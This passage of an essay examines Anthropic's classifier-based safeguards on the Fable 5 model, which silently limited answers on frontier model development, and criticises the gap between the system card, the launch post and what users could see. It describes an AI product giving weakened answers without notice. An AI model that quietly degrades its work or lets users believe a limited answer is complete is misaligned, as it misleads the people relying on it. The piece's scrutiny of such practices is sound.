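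The original dispute was about frontier model development. Anthropic says only that its false-positive rates as of September were lowest in that category, biology and distillation, and uses this to justify charging for blocked requests in all three. Without a figure for either the hidden or the visible safeguards, nobody outside the company can check whether false positives rose as predicted. The rate for frontier model development could be lower than the one for cybersecurity and still be much higher than it was when the safeguards were hidden.

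### The system card as a standing notice

The paragraph in the original system card was a standing notice, and in some ways a good one. It named the restricted subject and included examples and an estimate of how often the limit would apply, which is far more than Google's help page for Ask Photos provides. It was also useful to overseers, since critics found it within hours and learned enough from it to object. If Anthropic had left it out, outsiders might not have discovered the safeguards.

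The system card disclosed the limit to the public, but this was much less useful to someone using the model, because nothing showed users when the limit applied to them. Most users of Evo 2 can tell whether its published exclusion affects them, but Fable 5's users could not, because a classifier decided whether to apply the limit to each request. A researcher studying how language models store facts might realise that the work was close to the restricted subject, but could not know how the classifier would judge it.

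The launch post made this worse. Its promise to inform users covered only the three restrictions it listed, so it was literally true. But readers would naturally assume the list was complete, and that an answer without a notice came from Fable 5 at full strength. People who had read only the post therefore had more reason to trust a weakened answer than people who had not read it.

Anthropic has since published a much fuller standing notice for cybersecurity. In a post about Fable 5's return, it sorts requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign, with examples of each, and acknowledges blocking a large fraction of the low-risk requests as a precaution. A security team can use the list to decide whether the model suits a project, and the team sees a notice in the app when a request triggers the classifier. For frontier model development, the help page has only one line, with three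 examples.

Users of the newest model, Fable 5.2, have even less information. Its product page describes safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and recommends the model for improving machine-learning systems, but does not mention frontier model development. Anthropic may have dropped that restriction, but its launch post in June also didn't mention the restriction while it was in force.
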